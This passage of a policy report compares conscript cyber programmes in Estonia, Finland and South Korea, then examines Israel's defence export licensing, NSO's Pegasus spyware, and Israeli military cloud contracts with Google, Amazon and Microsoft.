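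Hurt and Sõmer report that Estonia's Cyber Command takes in around 40 conscripts twice a year, or about one in forty of the 3,298 people who began military service in 2019. Military service is compulsory for men, but joining the Cyber Command is voluntary, even for conscripts with computing degrees. Most recruits had graduated from university or worked in the field for a couple of years, and very few came straight from school without IT training or work experience. Estonian law allows time for this because it sets the age of liability for call-up at 17 to 27, according to the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, and students can postpone their service.

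The armed forces often know whom they want before the call-up. Some candidates get in touch themselves. In other cases, the Cyber Command or Defence League volunteers hear of a promising person through a school and suggest that the recruitment agency encourage them to apply. Candidates then take an IT test and have an interview. The interview matters because the national databases don't record a conscript's professional certificates or self-taught skills.

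According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*, conscripts spend ten weeks on basic infantry training, 11 weeks on a cyber course and 18 weeks on what the ministry calls an internship during their 11 months of service. The armed forces therefore get about four months of practical work from each person. Hurt and Sõmer conclude that service is too short to teach conscripts the whole subject from scratch. Education Estonia's *IT students have an opportunity to pass military service* describes a pilot programme that lets IT students combine service with their studies. The programme aims to give them knowledge of defence and experience at one of the country's largest employers, in addition to the skills they already have.

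The best evidence that skill moves from civilian life into defence, the reverse of the Israeli pattern, is the volunteer Cyber Defence Unit of Estonia's Defence League. Its members are not conscripts; they have ordinary jobs and owe the state no fixed term. The League founded the unit in 2011, and *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the cyberattacks of 2007, which Russia seems to have sponsored.

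Conscripts also take some skills back to the private sector. Huismans and colleagues note that the unit advertises itself as a place to improve practical skills that help in a private-sector career, which may be part of its appeal. The defence ministry also supports companies directly. Since 2019 it has backed CyberNorth, an accelerator that selects up to ten ideas a year and gives their developers money, mentoring and an introduction to the defence market. Start-ups can test products on the Open Cyber Range, a simulated network that the ministry helped to build. These programmes could well produce more companies than cyber conscription does, and they are open to founders who never served in the Cyber Command.

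Estonia largely reverses the Israeli flow, although universities and vocational schools supply much of the skill, and a recruit who has just finished a computing degree brings no skills from a civilian firm. The evidence is limited. Hurt and Sõmer interviewed officials in late 2019 and early 2020, both had worked for Estonia's defence establishment, and their "most" is an impression, with no percentage given. Still, the timetable of the service supports the same conclusion as the interviews.

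Huismans and colleagues report that institutions under Estonia's defence ministry have relatively little AI expertise, a weakness the country acknowledged in its defence AI strategy in 2025. This is another reason to doubt that the armed forces are training the technology sector, since they are more likely to learn about AI from companies than to teach them.

Estonia's armed forces also want to keep their conscripts. Some cyber conscripts sign up for active duty after their 11 months. ERR News' *Just 1 in 3 conscripts accepted as armed forces take 'gap year'* reports that when Estonia cut its call-up for 2026, selectors gave priority to applicants who saw their future in the military. This applied to conscripts in general, and the Cyber Command's share of the smaller intake is unclear. Still, a state that wanted conscription to supply start-ups with workers would be unlikely to favour applicants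 who plan to stay in the military.

Estonia has plenty of technical talent and its military makes good use of it, but most of the training happens before people enter the military, so the term "military talent pipeline" describes the country poorly.

### Finland: a handful of specialists and a large reserve

Finland trains more than 20,000 conscripts a year. According to Hurt and Sõmer, between 2 and 20 of them become cyber conscripts, or at most one in a thousand. There is no quota, because the Finnish Defence Forces would rather leave a post empty than fill it with someone unsuitable. Conscripts who staff an IT help desk or operate combat cameras are not counted as cyber conscripts, because they haven't passed the cyber test.

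In Finland, candidates volunteer after their service has begun. They take a test that includes reading code and system logs to spot anomalies, and those who pass have an interview and a security check. After about three months of basic training, they move to the Defence Forces' C5 Agency in Jyväskylä, which provides IT services and cyber defence to the high command. They learn mostly on the job, from military staff. Finnish service lasts 165, 255 or 347 days, with the longest term for future officers and the most demanding specialist posts. The Defence Forces look for recruits at Disobey, a hacker convention, and Assembly, a computer-gaming event.

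Technical military service is meant to fill wartime posts in the reserve, which changes what counts as success. A reservist who spends ten years at a cybersecurity company becomes more useful to the army every year, at the company's expense. Finnish officials told Hurt and Sõmer that they cooperate with companies more than with universities, partly to learn from the companies. One interviewee said that military pay attracts mainly young graduates and people in their fifties who care more about interesting work than money. A reserve also gives the army access to people in mid-career.

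Finnish employers value service. Hurt and Sõmer write that young people who have done neither military nor civilian service are often less attractive on the labour market. But most men have served, so service doesn't mark anyone out as exceptional in the way that membership of Unit 8200 does. Cyber conscripts receive their own certificate, which could in principle set them apart, but at most 20 people a year earn one, so few employers will have seen it.

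Judging by the 2019–20 figures, Finland has a well-organised cyber reserve but only the beginnings of a talent pipeline. It had so few cyber conscripts that they could not explain much about the Finnish technology industry even if every one of them later founded a company. Newer intakes may be larger, since several of the countries in the comparison planned to expand.

### South Korea: copying Talpiot

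South Korea has about five times Israel's population and is not a small state, but it is useful here because it copied Talpiot and some of the results are public. The Korean programme had economic aims from the start. In their Korean-language study *Introducing a Korean-Style Talpiot* (2013), Nam, Jeong and Song presented military service as a resource for a "start-up nation" and complained that defence research produced few new companies and jobs.

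South Korea's Science and Technology Specialist Officer programme began in 2014 and chose about 25 second-year undergraduates each year, at first from KAIST and three other science universities, according to Asia Economy's *'Defense Science' Experts Now Trained at the Military Academy*. The state pays their tuition and adds courses in defence science and entrepreneurship. After graduation they become officers and spend three years at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the state's weapons laboratory.

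The programme fared poorly in a 2021 parliamentary audit. Kim (2021), in *Science and Technology Officers Employed in Irrelevant Fields... Research Also Inadequate*, reports that of the 38 officers discharged from the first two cohorts, 20 had gone on to further study, 14 had found jobs and one had started a business, which leaves three unaccounted for. None worked at the ADD. Carmaking employed three, more than any other industry.

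The failure at the ADD was partly due to bureaucracy. The laboratory's rules allowed it to hire researchers with a bachelor's degree, but its job advertisements required a master's or a doctorate, so the officers could not apply for the work they had been doing. They had also done little research. Excluding projects that recurred from year to year, the officers averaged 2.92 research tasks each in three years, and five of them completed only one.

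The career figures came too early to be conclusive. A student selected in 2014 could not have finished university and three years' service before about 2020, and more than half of the group were studying again by the time of the audit. One founder among 38 people in their twenties is not comparable with the share of entrepreneurs among Talpiot's graduates, whose careers span up to four decades. It is more damaging that none of the group was working at the ADD, because keeping researchers in defence was the programme's main purpose.

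Cho Seung-rae, the legislator who obtained the figures, suggested recruiting master's students, and the government later did so. It planned to double the intake to 50 a year from 2025, half of them at master's level, according to Asia Economy's *Increasing Competition for Science and Technology Officer Selection*. In April 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT opened a second round of applications to the first master's cohort for engineers and computer scientists, but in the end it selected only 15 people, as Lee reported for the news site DigitalToday.

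For 2026 the ministry again sought 25, plus 12 undergraduates who planned to start a master's the following year. The programme offers 900,000 won a month during the degree, according to its 2026 recruitment guide, which lists the ability to found technology companies among the skills officers should gain. The first master's officers are due to receive their commissions in June 2027 and should leave in 2030, so nobody can yet judge whether the change worked.

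South Korea found it easier to copy Talpiot's curriculum than its ability to attract applicants. The Korean programme had 4.24 applicants per place at its last reported count, up from 3.16 in 2021, compared with about 170 for Talpiot. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the Korean applicants had already passed a hard selection to enter good universities. But the Korean state has to persuade these students to apply while also offering them an alternative that many would find more comfortable.

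South Korean graduates in science and engineering can do research instead of military service. They spend three years at an approved laboratory, while other conscripts serve 18 to 21 months in the regular forces, according to Park (2026), in *Military duty alternative revives for large conglomerates after 14 years*. Specialist officers also serve three years. The National Research Foundation of Korea (2026) announced 530 research places for 2026 at graduate schools alone, more than ten times the planned intake of specialist officers.

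From 2027 the government will extend this route in AI by letting researchers serve at the laboratories of large companies, which have had no new places since 2013. The Straits Times' *South Korea reopens military service alternative for AI talent* (2026) reports that the plan has 240 places for AI researchers with a master's degree, 120 of them at large companies and the rest at public and defence-industry institutes. To qualify for a recommendation, a company must spend at least 5% of its revenue on research and must not compete directly with smaller firms. Only four companies qualified, including Samsung Electronics and LG Electronics, and they asked for 81 people. The places run only until the end of 2029.

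This is nearly the opposite of Talpiot, because South Korea gives up a soldier to keep a researcher in industry. The government says it does this to strengthen the domestic AI industry and keep specialists from moving abroad. For a country that wants AI companies, the Korean method is more direct, because it doesn't depend on military experience being useful in civilian work. The officer programme had released 38 people by 2021, too few to have produced South Korea's five notable AI models of 2025.

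### Length of service and the direction of flow

In the table, "missing" means there is no figure to compare, not that the figure is zero. The Israeli rows serve as a benchmark.

| Scheme | Compulsory or voluntary | People a year | Years owed | Main direction of skills | Evidence of company formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Talpiot | Compulsory service, with extra years for those who join | About 50 | About 9 | From defence to civilian life | About a quarter of graduates became entrepreneurs |
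| Israel: Unit 8200 | Compulsory service; the unit selects | About 1,250 (estimate) | About 4 on average | From defence to civilian life | More than 1,000 companies founded by veterans |
| Singapore: Cyber Specialists | Compulsory service; voluntary contract | About 60, rising to 90 (2018 plan) | 3 or 4, including national service | Both ways; outward by design | Missing |
| Estonia: cyber conscription | Compulsory service; voluntary role | About 80 (2019–20) | 11 months | From civilian life to defence | Missing |
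| Estonia: Cyber Defence Unit | Voluntary | Missing | None | From civilian life to defence | Missing |
| Finland: cyber conscripts | Compulsory service; voluntary role | 2 to 20 (2019–20) | Up to 11.5 months | From civilian life to defence and the reserve | Missing |
| South Korea: specialist officers | Compulsory service for men; voluntary programme | About 25; 50 planned from 2025 | 3 after the degree | From university to defence, then mostly back to study | 1 founder among 38 (2021) |
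| South Korea: research in place of service | Compulsory service for men; voluntary alternative | 530 at graduate schools (2026); 240 in AI (2027) | 3 | Researchers stay in civilian or defence laboratories | Missing |

Length of service seems to explain most of the pattern. An army that has conscripts for 11 months, and needs several of those months for training, has a strong incentive to pick people who can already program. If it has them for four years, it has time to teach them, and they leave knowing things they could not have learned elsewhere. Singapore lengthened its contracts for the roles that need more training. Estonia's planned move to twelve months for everyone adds only a month for cyber conscripts, too little to change the incentive to pick people who already have the skills.

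Long service is not enough, though, as South Korea's officers discovered at the ADD, and it is not the only way to give conscripts something employers value. Hurt and Sõmer describe how Swiss cyber conscripts can prepare during their service for a three-day civilian exam and leave with a federal certificate in cybersecurity. Swiss companies are short of people with these skills and want to hire them. Most of them had already completed an IT apprenticeship, so the army adds a qualification that employers trust to skills the conscripts already had.

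Numbers alone do not explain the difference from Israel. Estonia's 80 cyber conscripts a year come to about 59 per million inhabitants, about half the figure for Israel's Unit 8200 (roughly 121 per million), while Finland has fewer than four per million. Some of the Estonian conscripts will surely found companies later, but it will be hard to credit the army, since most could do the work before they enlisted.

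## Israel's exports of spyware and military AI

Veterans of Israel's technical units have founded companies that sell weapons and surveillance tools abroad, and the Israeli state decides which foreign governments may buy them. Israel's defence firms signed export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, the fifth annual record in a row. The most notorious Israeli export is Pegasus, a program for breaking into phones. It is not an AI product, but its history is the best public evidence of how Israel licenses a powerful digital tool, and no AI system has a comparable public record.

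### Two licences and a promise

Pressure for a modern export law came largely from the United States, which objected in 2004 to Israel working on Harpy drones it had earlier sold to China. Israel set up the Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) inside the defence ministry in 2006. Parliament passed the export law in 2007, after more than two years of coordination that included the United States, according to Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law* (2007).

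Suppose an Israeli start-up wants to sell its camera system, which recognises vehicles at night, to another country's border police. The *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007, translated by the Israel Ministry of Defense) classes police and intelligence agencies, like armies, as "defense forces", so this is a defence export.

The company first joins a register of exporters. It then needs a marketing licence before it may pitch the system to anyone. The law defines marketing as any activity meant to promote a sale, in speech or writing, in Israel or abroad, whether or not a sale follows. An advisory committee chaired by a defence ministry official considers the application. Two members come from the foreign ministry, and the defence minister can add people from the army, the Mossad, the Shin Bet security service, the police and the prison service.

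If the foreign ministry's representative objects to a decision at this stage and the committee disagrees, the dispute goes to a senior official from each ministry, then to the two directors-general, and finally to a committee of ministers under the prime minister.

The marketing licence lets the company negotiate, but it needs a separate export licence to deliver anything, and approval isn't guaranteed. At the export stage, the law only requires DECA to consult the foreign ministry, so diplomats have most of their formal power at the marketing stage, before a contract is at stake.

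DECA can also demand written promises from the company, the buyer and the buyer's government about who will use the system and for what. Its instructions require the foreign client to sign if the marketing licence or the agency requires it. For cyber and intelligence systems, the buying state must always sign, as Israel National News reported in 2021.

After delivery, the company reports to DECA every year and keeps records for ten years. It needs a further licence before it lets the border police pass the system on or use it for a new purpose. Breaking the main licensing rules carries three years in prison or a large fine, and five years in severe cases, such as a sale to an enemy state. These duties apply only to the Israeli side, so a foreign police force that breaks its promise commits no offence under this law. Israel's main remedy is to revoke the licence or refuse the next one.

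DECA processed 16,566 applications for marketing licences in 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Outlines Strategic Defense Export Priorities at DECA Annual Conference*. In 2026 it had processed about 16,000 more by late November, along with about 5,900 applications for new export licences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel targets $20 billion in defense exports by next year*. These totals don't show how many applications DECA refused, which would be the best indicator of how strict the system is.

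### Control lists from a club Israel has not joined

Most of Israel's list of products that need an export licence comes from abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 member states, keeps one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods and technologies, both agreed by consensus among its members. Israel's export law refers to these lists, and to the Missile Technology Control Regime's list of missiles and their parts, "as periodically updated", so Israel follows changes to them without having a vote.

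Israel treats an item on the dual-use list as a defence export only if a military, police or intelligence body will use it. The economy ministry generally licenses sales of the same item to civilian customers, according to *Israel Export Control Information*, a guide from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added systems for running "intrusion software" to the dual-use list in 2013. The defence ministry licenses the spyware Pegasus because it is sold to police forces and intelligence agencies.

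Following the Wassenaar lists reassures allies and restricts Israel little, because Israel would still choose its own buyers even if it joined. But Israel also inherits the lists' gaps. Russia is a member, and the need for its consent has slowed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A proposed Israeli law would partly address these gaps. *Israel's Proposed New Dual-Use Export Control Law*, a client note from the law firm Shibolet, describes a power to control unlisted items if the authorities warn the exporter of a dangerous use, such as helping to make chemical weapons.

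### Pegasus and NSO Group

Niv Karmi, Shalev Hulio and Omri Lavie founded NSO Group in 2010 and named it after their initials. Karmi came from intelligence work but soon left the company, while Hulio and Lavie were civilian entrepreneurs. But nearly all of NSO's researchers were intelligence veterans, many of them from Unit 8200, Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in January 2022. NSO's spyware, Pegasus, lets its operator read encrypted messages on an infected phone and switch on the microphone and camera. Some versions can infect a phone without any action by the victim.

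NSO needed the defence ministry's approval for every foreign sale, and Bergman and Mazzetti argued that Israel used this power as a diplomatic tool. Mexico and Panama moved towards Israel in United Nations votes after they acquired Pegasus. The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco, which normalised relations with Israel in 2020, also had access to it. Timing alone can't prove a bargain, since the Gulf states also shared Israel's fear of Iran. But the defence ministry openly describes exports as a way "to influence foreign policy" in its announcement of the 2025 figures, quoted in Fabian (2026), *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*. It remains uncertain what Israel received for any particular licence.

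The evidence of misuse is stronger, because researchers can find traces of Pegasus on phones. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the Emirates. In 2022 Citizen Lab and the campaign group Access Now confirmed infections among 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. In 2021 a consortium of newspapers worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The list is weaker evidence, because a number's presence on it did not prove an attack. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

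The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, so American firms needed a licence to supply it and would normally be refused one. Later that month, Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37, removing countries including Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. Defense Mirror's *Israel Tightens Supervision of Cyber Exporters* (2021) reported that on 6 December the defence ministry announced a stricter promise for buyers of cyber systems. Buyers had to agree to use the systems only against terrorism and serious crime, and accept that criticising a government was not in itself terrorism. Citizen Lab had published its findings on Mansoor five years earlier, so American pressure probably influenced these changes more than the evidence of misuse did.

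In July 2020 the Tel Aviv District Court rejected an Amnesty-backed petition to make the Defence Ministry revoke NSO's export licence. The court found too little evidence of misuse and described the ministry's oversight as thorough.

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in a US court in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. A judge found NSO liable in 2024, and a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton called that sum excessive but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again.

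In June 2026 Meta accused NSO of breaking the order with new phishing attempts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Hamilton rejected the complaint in October. According to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026), WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their technical traits. WhatsApp would not describe the investigator's method in detail because it feared helping spyware makers avoid detection, and the judge wanted clearer proof. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosure. The people best placed to prove misuse may therefore be unable to do so in court without weakening their defences.

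A group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control of NSO in October 2025. The company said that its headquarters would stay in Israel and that the Israeli defence ministry would continue to supervise it. NSO was still on the American trade blacklist in June 2026, and it is also subject to an American court order. Israel keeps the power to approve its customers.

The United States has not shunned the whole industry. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, signed a contract in 2024 with the spyware company Paragon. Paragon's military ties, unlike NSO's, extend to its founders, who include Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Unit 8200.

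### What the export figures say about AI

Europe bought 36% of Israel's defense exports in 2025 and the Asia-Pacific region bought 32%, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). The Middle East and North Africa accounted for 15%, North America for 13%, and Latin America and Africa for 2% each. Sales to the Asia-Pacific region rose from about $3.4 billion in 2024 to $6.1 billion in 2025. Sales to Europe fell from $7.9 billion to $6.9 billion because the 2024 figure included a very large sale of Arrow 3 missile interceptors to Germany.

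According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026), these figures count signed contracts that companies reported to the ministry. Delivery can take years. The update says exports quadrupled in a decade, but its yearly totals rise 3.3 times, from $5.8 billion in 2015 to $19.2 billion in 2025.

The breakdown by product has no category for AI, so the table shows the product types most likely to contain it. The 2024 shares come from the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports*, from Fabian for observation systems, and from Globes' *Israel's defense exports hit new record* for air defence. The dollar values were calculated by multiplying the rounded shares by the 2025 total.

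| Product type | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 | Approximate value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 48% | 29% | $5.6 billion |
| Observation and optronics (cameras and sensors) | 6% | 22% | $4.2 billion |
| Command, control and communications | 2% | 7% | $1.3 billion |
| Drones | 1% | 4% | $0.8 billion |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 4% | 2% | $0.4 billion |
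| Everything else | 39% | 36% | $6.9 billion |

The official figures don't show how much AI Israel exports. Counting every contract for sensors, command systems, drones and cyber tools as AI would give 35% of the total, or about $6.7 billion. That would be far too high, because much of this is lenses, radios and airframes, and it would still leave out any AI in the missile systems.

Cyber sales, which made Israel notorious, are a small and shrinking part of the business. They fell by about a third, from roughly $590 million to $380 million, while total exports rose by 30%. They may still matter more to diplomacy than their price suggests, because a ruler who fears the opposition can place great value on spyware that costs a few million dollars. The ministry did not name the buyers.

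### Three products and their buyers

Individual products are better evidence than the totals if the buyer is known. Smart Shooter's SMASH is a rifle sight that uses computer vision to follow a target. The soldier chooses the target and squeezes the trigger, but the rifle fires only when the software calculates that the shot will hit. In 2023 the British army ordered £4.6 million worth of the sights, mainly to shoot down small drones.

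State-owned Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harop, a drone that circles over an area and dives into its target. An operator normally picks the target from the drone's video. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2020, and India has also bought them.

Its predecessor, the Harpy, operates with less human control. It searches for radar signals and attacks their source without an operator's approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, although it does not use machine learning. China bought it in the 1990s, so Israel was exporting autonomous weapons decades before the present AI boom, without needing large computers or anything like a frontier model.

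Other cases are harder to use as evidence. The defence company Elbit sold its uncrewed boat, the Seagull, to an East Asian state that nobody has publicly named, and outsiders believe the boat uses AI but have not confirmed it.

### What a licence does not catch

The definitions in the 2007 export law fit some kinds of AI trade much better than others. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If the start-up in the earlier example emailed the weights of its vehicle-recognition model to the border police, it would almost certainly need a licence, because the law covers information required to use defence equipment, in any medium. A general-purpose model built for civilian customers would probably fall outside the law, even if a foreign army later adapted it, because the Wassenaar lists have no general entry for model weights. For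 dual-use technology, the law also exempts basic research and information that is already public, which would seem to include openly published weights.

Export controls apply even less clearly to cloud access, because a foreign army can query a model on an Israeli server without the model leaving the server. DECA could call this a "defense service" if the answers concerned the design or operation of weapons, but a subscription to an ordinary AI service doesn't obviously qualify.

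Governments can restrict access to models if they have power over the companies that make them. i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States imposed sweeping limits on the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of their hacking abilities. Israel has no company with comparable models to restrict.

Israel's export control law covers instruction and advice about defence equipment, and passing on know-how by word of mouth. An Israeli citizen who trains a foreign army to operate an export-controlled drone therefore needs a licence, even if the training takes place abroad. But the Defense Export Controls Agency (DECA) would have trouble finding out about a private conversation in another country. The law also doesn't restrict general skills, so an engineer who learned to write software in Unit 8200 can join a laboratory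 in California without a licence.

A bigger gap in Israel's export controls is that Israelis can move the whole business abroad. The law treats a company as Israeli if it is incorporated in Israel, or if it has its centre of business there and Israelis control it. A company that Israelis incorporate and run in Greece is therefore foreign, although its Israeli employees keep some legal duties of their own. Tal Dilian, a former commander of Unit 81, the army's secret technology unit, built up the spyware group Intellexa in Cyprus and Greece. He drew on skills he had developed in Israeli service, but the defence ministry could not control the resulting product the way it controls Pegasus. The United States sanctioned him in 2024.

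Some military capability leaves the country with the state's approval. Globes reports that buyers often require Israeli firms to move knowledge and production lines abroad, in many cases amounting to about 30% of a deal. These buyers learn to make the weapons as well as use them. Foreigners can also buy the company itself, as an Emirati group did with the Estonian robot maker Milrem. According to The Jerusalem Post, mergers and acquisitions in Israeli aviation and defence totalled $3.26 billion in the first half of 2026, and American buyers accounted for about 45% of the deals examined.

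### The ministry's case and its critics

DECA's *Message from Director* describes the agency's work as "continuous balancing between national security needs alongside political considerations and international commitments", along with the needs of industry. The agency can reasonably argue that its rules are strict, since Israel controls arms sales from the first sales pitch, while many countries let firms promote weapons freely and require a licence only when there is something to ship. NSO argues that police need tools like Pegasus to investigate terrorists who use encrypted phones, and says it cuts off clients who abuse them.

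The critics' best argument is that outsiders can't check whether officials apply the rules well. Israel keeps a list of 110 "permitted countries", to which exporters can sell more easily. The ministry describes them as stable states that respect human rights, but the list is secret, according to Ynet's *Israel to ease defense export rules*. (This is a different list from the 37 countries that could buy cyber tools.)

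*Aspects of the Ministry of Defense's Supervision and Control* (2025), an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel, also found weaknesses in how the ministry oversees the middlemen whom defence companies pay to win contracts. The companies had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to them for deals from 2022 to 2024. The ministry didn't keep track of who the middlemen were or require exporters to disclose them, even though some are former senior defence officials. In a deal that began in 2020, officials stopped a very large fee only because they happened to hear of it. The audit covered bribery and conflicts of interest, not human rights, but a ministry that doesn't know who is arranging a sale can't easily vouch for the rest of it. Parliament published only parts of the audit, on security grounds.

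The ministry also has an interest in approving exports. Its director-general, Amir Baram, has said that the budget for building up the armed forces "relies heavily" on export partnerships. About $10 billion of the 2025 export total came through agreements between governments, in which the ministry helps make the sales it supervises. Victims of misused systems are not represented on the advisory committee.

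Israel is loosening its defence export rules. In 2025 the Ministry of Defense announced a single licence for most unclassified products and a large increase in the number of countries for which exporters could skip the marketing licence (*Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports*). Israel Hayom (2025) reports that a committee also recommended exemptions for some classified products, though these would require new legislation. In 2026 a parliamentary committee approved the first stage of the reform, which shortens waiting times, according to CTech's *Israel moves to accelerate defense exports as global arms competition intensifies*. The ministry promises tougher enforcement in return.

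Dropping the marketing licence would save companies much paperwork, but it would also remove the stage at which the foreign ministry can force a dispute up to the prime minister. Unless the reform gives diplomats a new way to object, they would have only a right to be consulted. This matters little for a radar exported to Denmark, but it could matter a lot for an AI surveillance system exported to a government that was stable when it joined the secret list and has since begun to arrest journalists.

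### Capability without rules

Israel is clearly a capability exporter. Its firms sell to every inhabited region, and buyers often get the means of production as well. An official now projects $100 billion in defence exports over five years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel projects $100 billion in defense exports over next five years*. That averages $20 billion a year, barely more than in 2025. Israel exports military and cyber technology, some of which includes AI, but none of the products with known buyers is a frontier model. Military training explains part of this success, most clearly in spyware, where veterans do much of the engineering and have founded some of the firms.

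The case for Israel as a norm-setter is weak. Other states write the control lists it uses. Its most original rule, introduced in 2021, requires foreign governments buying cyber systems to promise to meet a standard of conduct. But they sign the promise to obtain a product, and there is no evidence that another exporting country has copied the rule into its own law.

Israeli spyware led to new international rules, but other governments proposed them. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on limits for the sale and use of commercial hacking tools. Israel was not among the more than twenty states that backed its founding declaration.

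## Israel's military cloud contracts and its dependence on American suppliers

Israel's ministries and army rent storage, processing power and AI services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies own the machines and could in principle cut Israel off, much as Israel can end a foreign police force's access to Israeli spyware by revoking a licence. Whether the companies may do so depends largely on the contract, and Israel has signed two very different kinds.

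### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry chose Amazon Web Services and Google to supply cloud services to the public sector and the military. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach 2021) puts the value of the project, called Nimbus, at $1.2 billion. Microsoft, Oracle and IBM lost the tender, and Microsoft and Oracle went to court to delay the announcement. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that the contract runs for seven years. That is about $170 million a year split between the two companies, a modest sum for firms of their size.

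Israel planned for a boycott when it drafted the tender. Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, said in 2021 that the ministry had considered the possibility of a shutdown. Data Center Dynamics reported that the resulting terms bar the suppliers from halting services to the government, in whole or in part. According to an investigation that The Wire republished, leaked finance ministry documents later showed that Google and Amazon may not suspend an Israeli agency's access even if it breaks their standard terms of use.

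The same documents describe a secret signal known as the "winking mechanism". If an American court orders Google to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone, Google must pay Israel 1,000 shekels within 24 hours of the transfer. Israel can work out which country has its data from the amount, which is based on that country's dialling code. The code is 1 for the United States and 39 for Italy, so the payment for Italy would be 3,900 shekels. Both companies deny that they would evade their legal obligations, and it isn't known whether either has made such a payment.

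Google says that Nimbus serves ministries that accept its terms of service, and that it is "not directed at" secret or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. But a 63-page Israeli procurement document requires two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to use the Nimbus clouds, according to a 2024 report by The Intercept reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Arms makers also need computing for payroll and email, so the requirement doesn't prove that they design weapons there. However, Google's phrase "not directed at" describes the contract's purpose and doesn't prohibit them from doing so.

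Amazon has mostly stayed silent. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote to Amazon and Google about their human-rights promises. Neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the letter. If Google's account and the leaked documents are both accurate, Google's terms apply to the Israeli government, but Google has given up the usual penalty for breaking them.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

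Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender but kept its own contracts with the defence ministry, under its standard terms. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine published a joint investigation into Microsoft's storage of Israeli intelligence data under those contracts. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

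According to these sources, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and people in the unit spoke of "a million calls an hour".

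The leaked documents suggest Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025. That would be about 200 million hours of audio, but dozens of army units used Azure, and the files don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, or roughly 140 million hours at the same rate.

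It is unclear how much the unit needed Microsoft. Some sources said the army's own servers could not hold so much material. Another said buying servers and processors would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Azure, and attributed the choice to Sariel's enthusiasm. Others in the unit disliked keeping secrets overseas. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry had also warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The unit went ahead anyway, so its dependence was at least partly a choice.

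Israel's talent pipeline also helped. Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200, which made the work "much easier", according to one intelligence source. Lists of companies founded by veterans don't show how the military benefits from having former colleagues at a foreign supplier.

The same ties became a liability for Microsoft. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company's inquiry looked at employees in Tel Aviv who felt torn between their obligations to Microsoft and their support for the Israeli army after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

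Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft was helping or had ever helped it store or process data, but Microsoft's own records soon made this denial hard to believe.

### What Microsoft ended and what it kept

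In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first internal review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own machines or what happens in the Israeli government clouds that other companies run. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a comparison of technology companies by the human-rights institute IHRB, attributes the review's result to the most knowledgeable employees telling the reviewers the least.

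On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found evidence that the ministry had used AI services and had stored data in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

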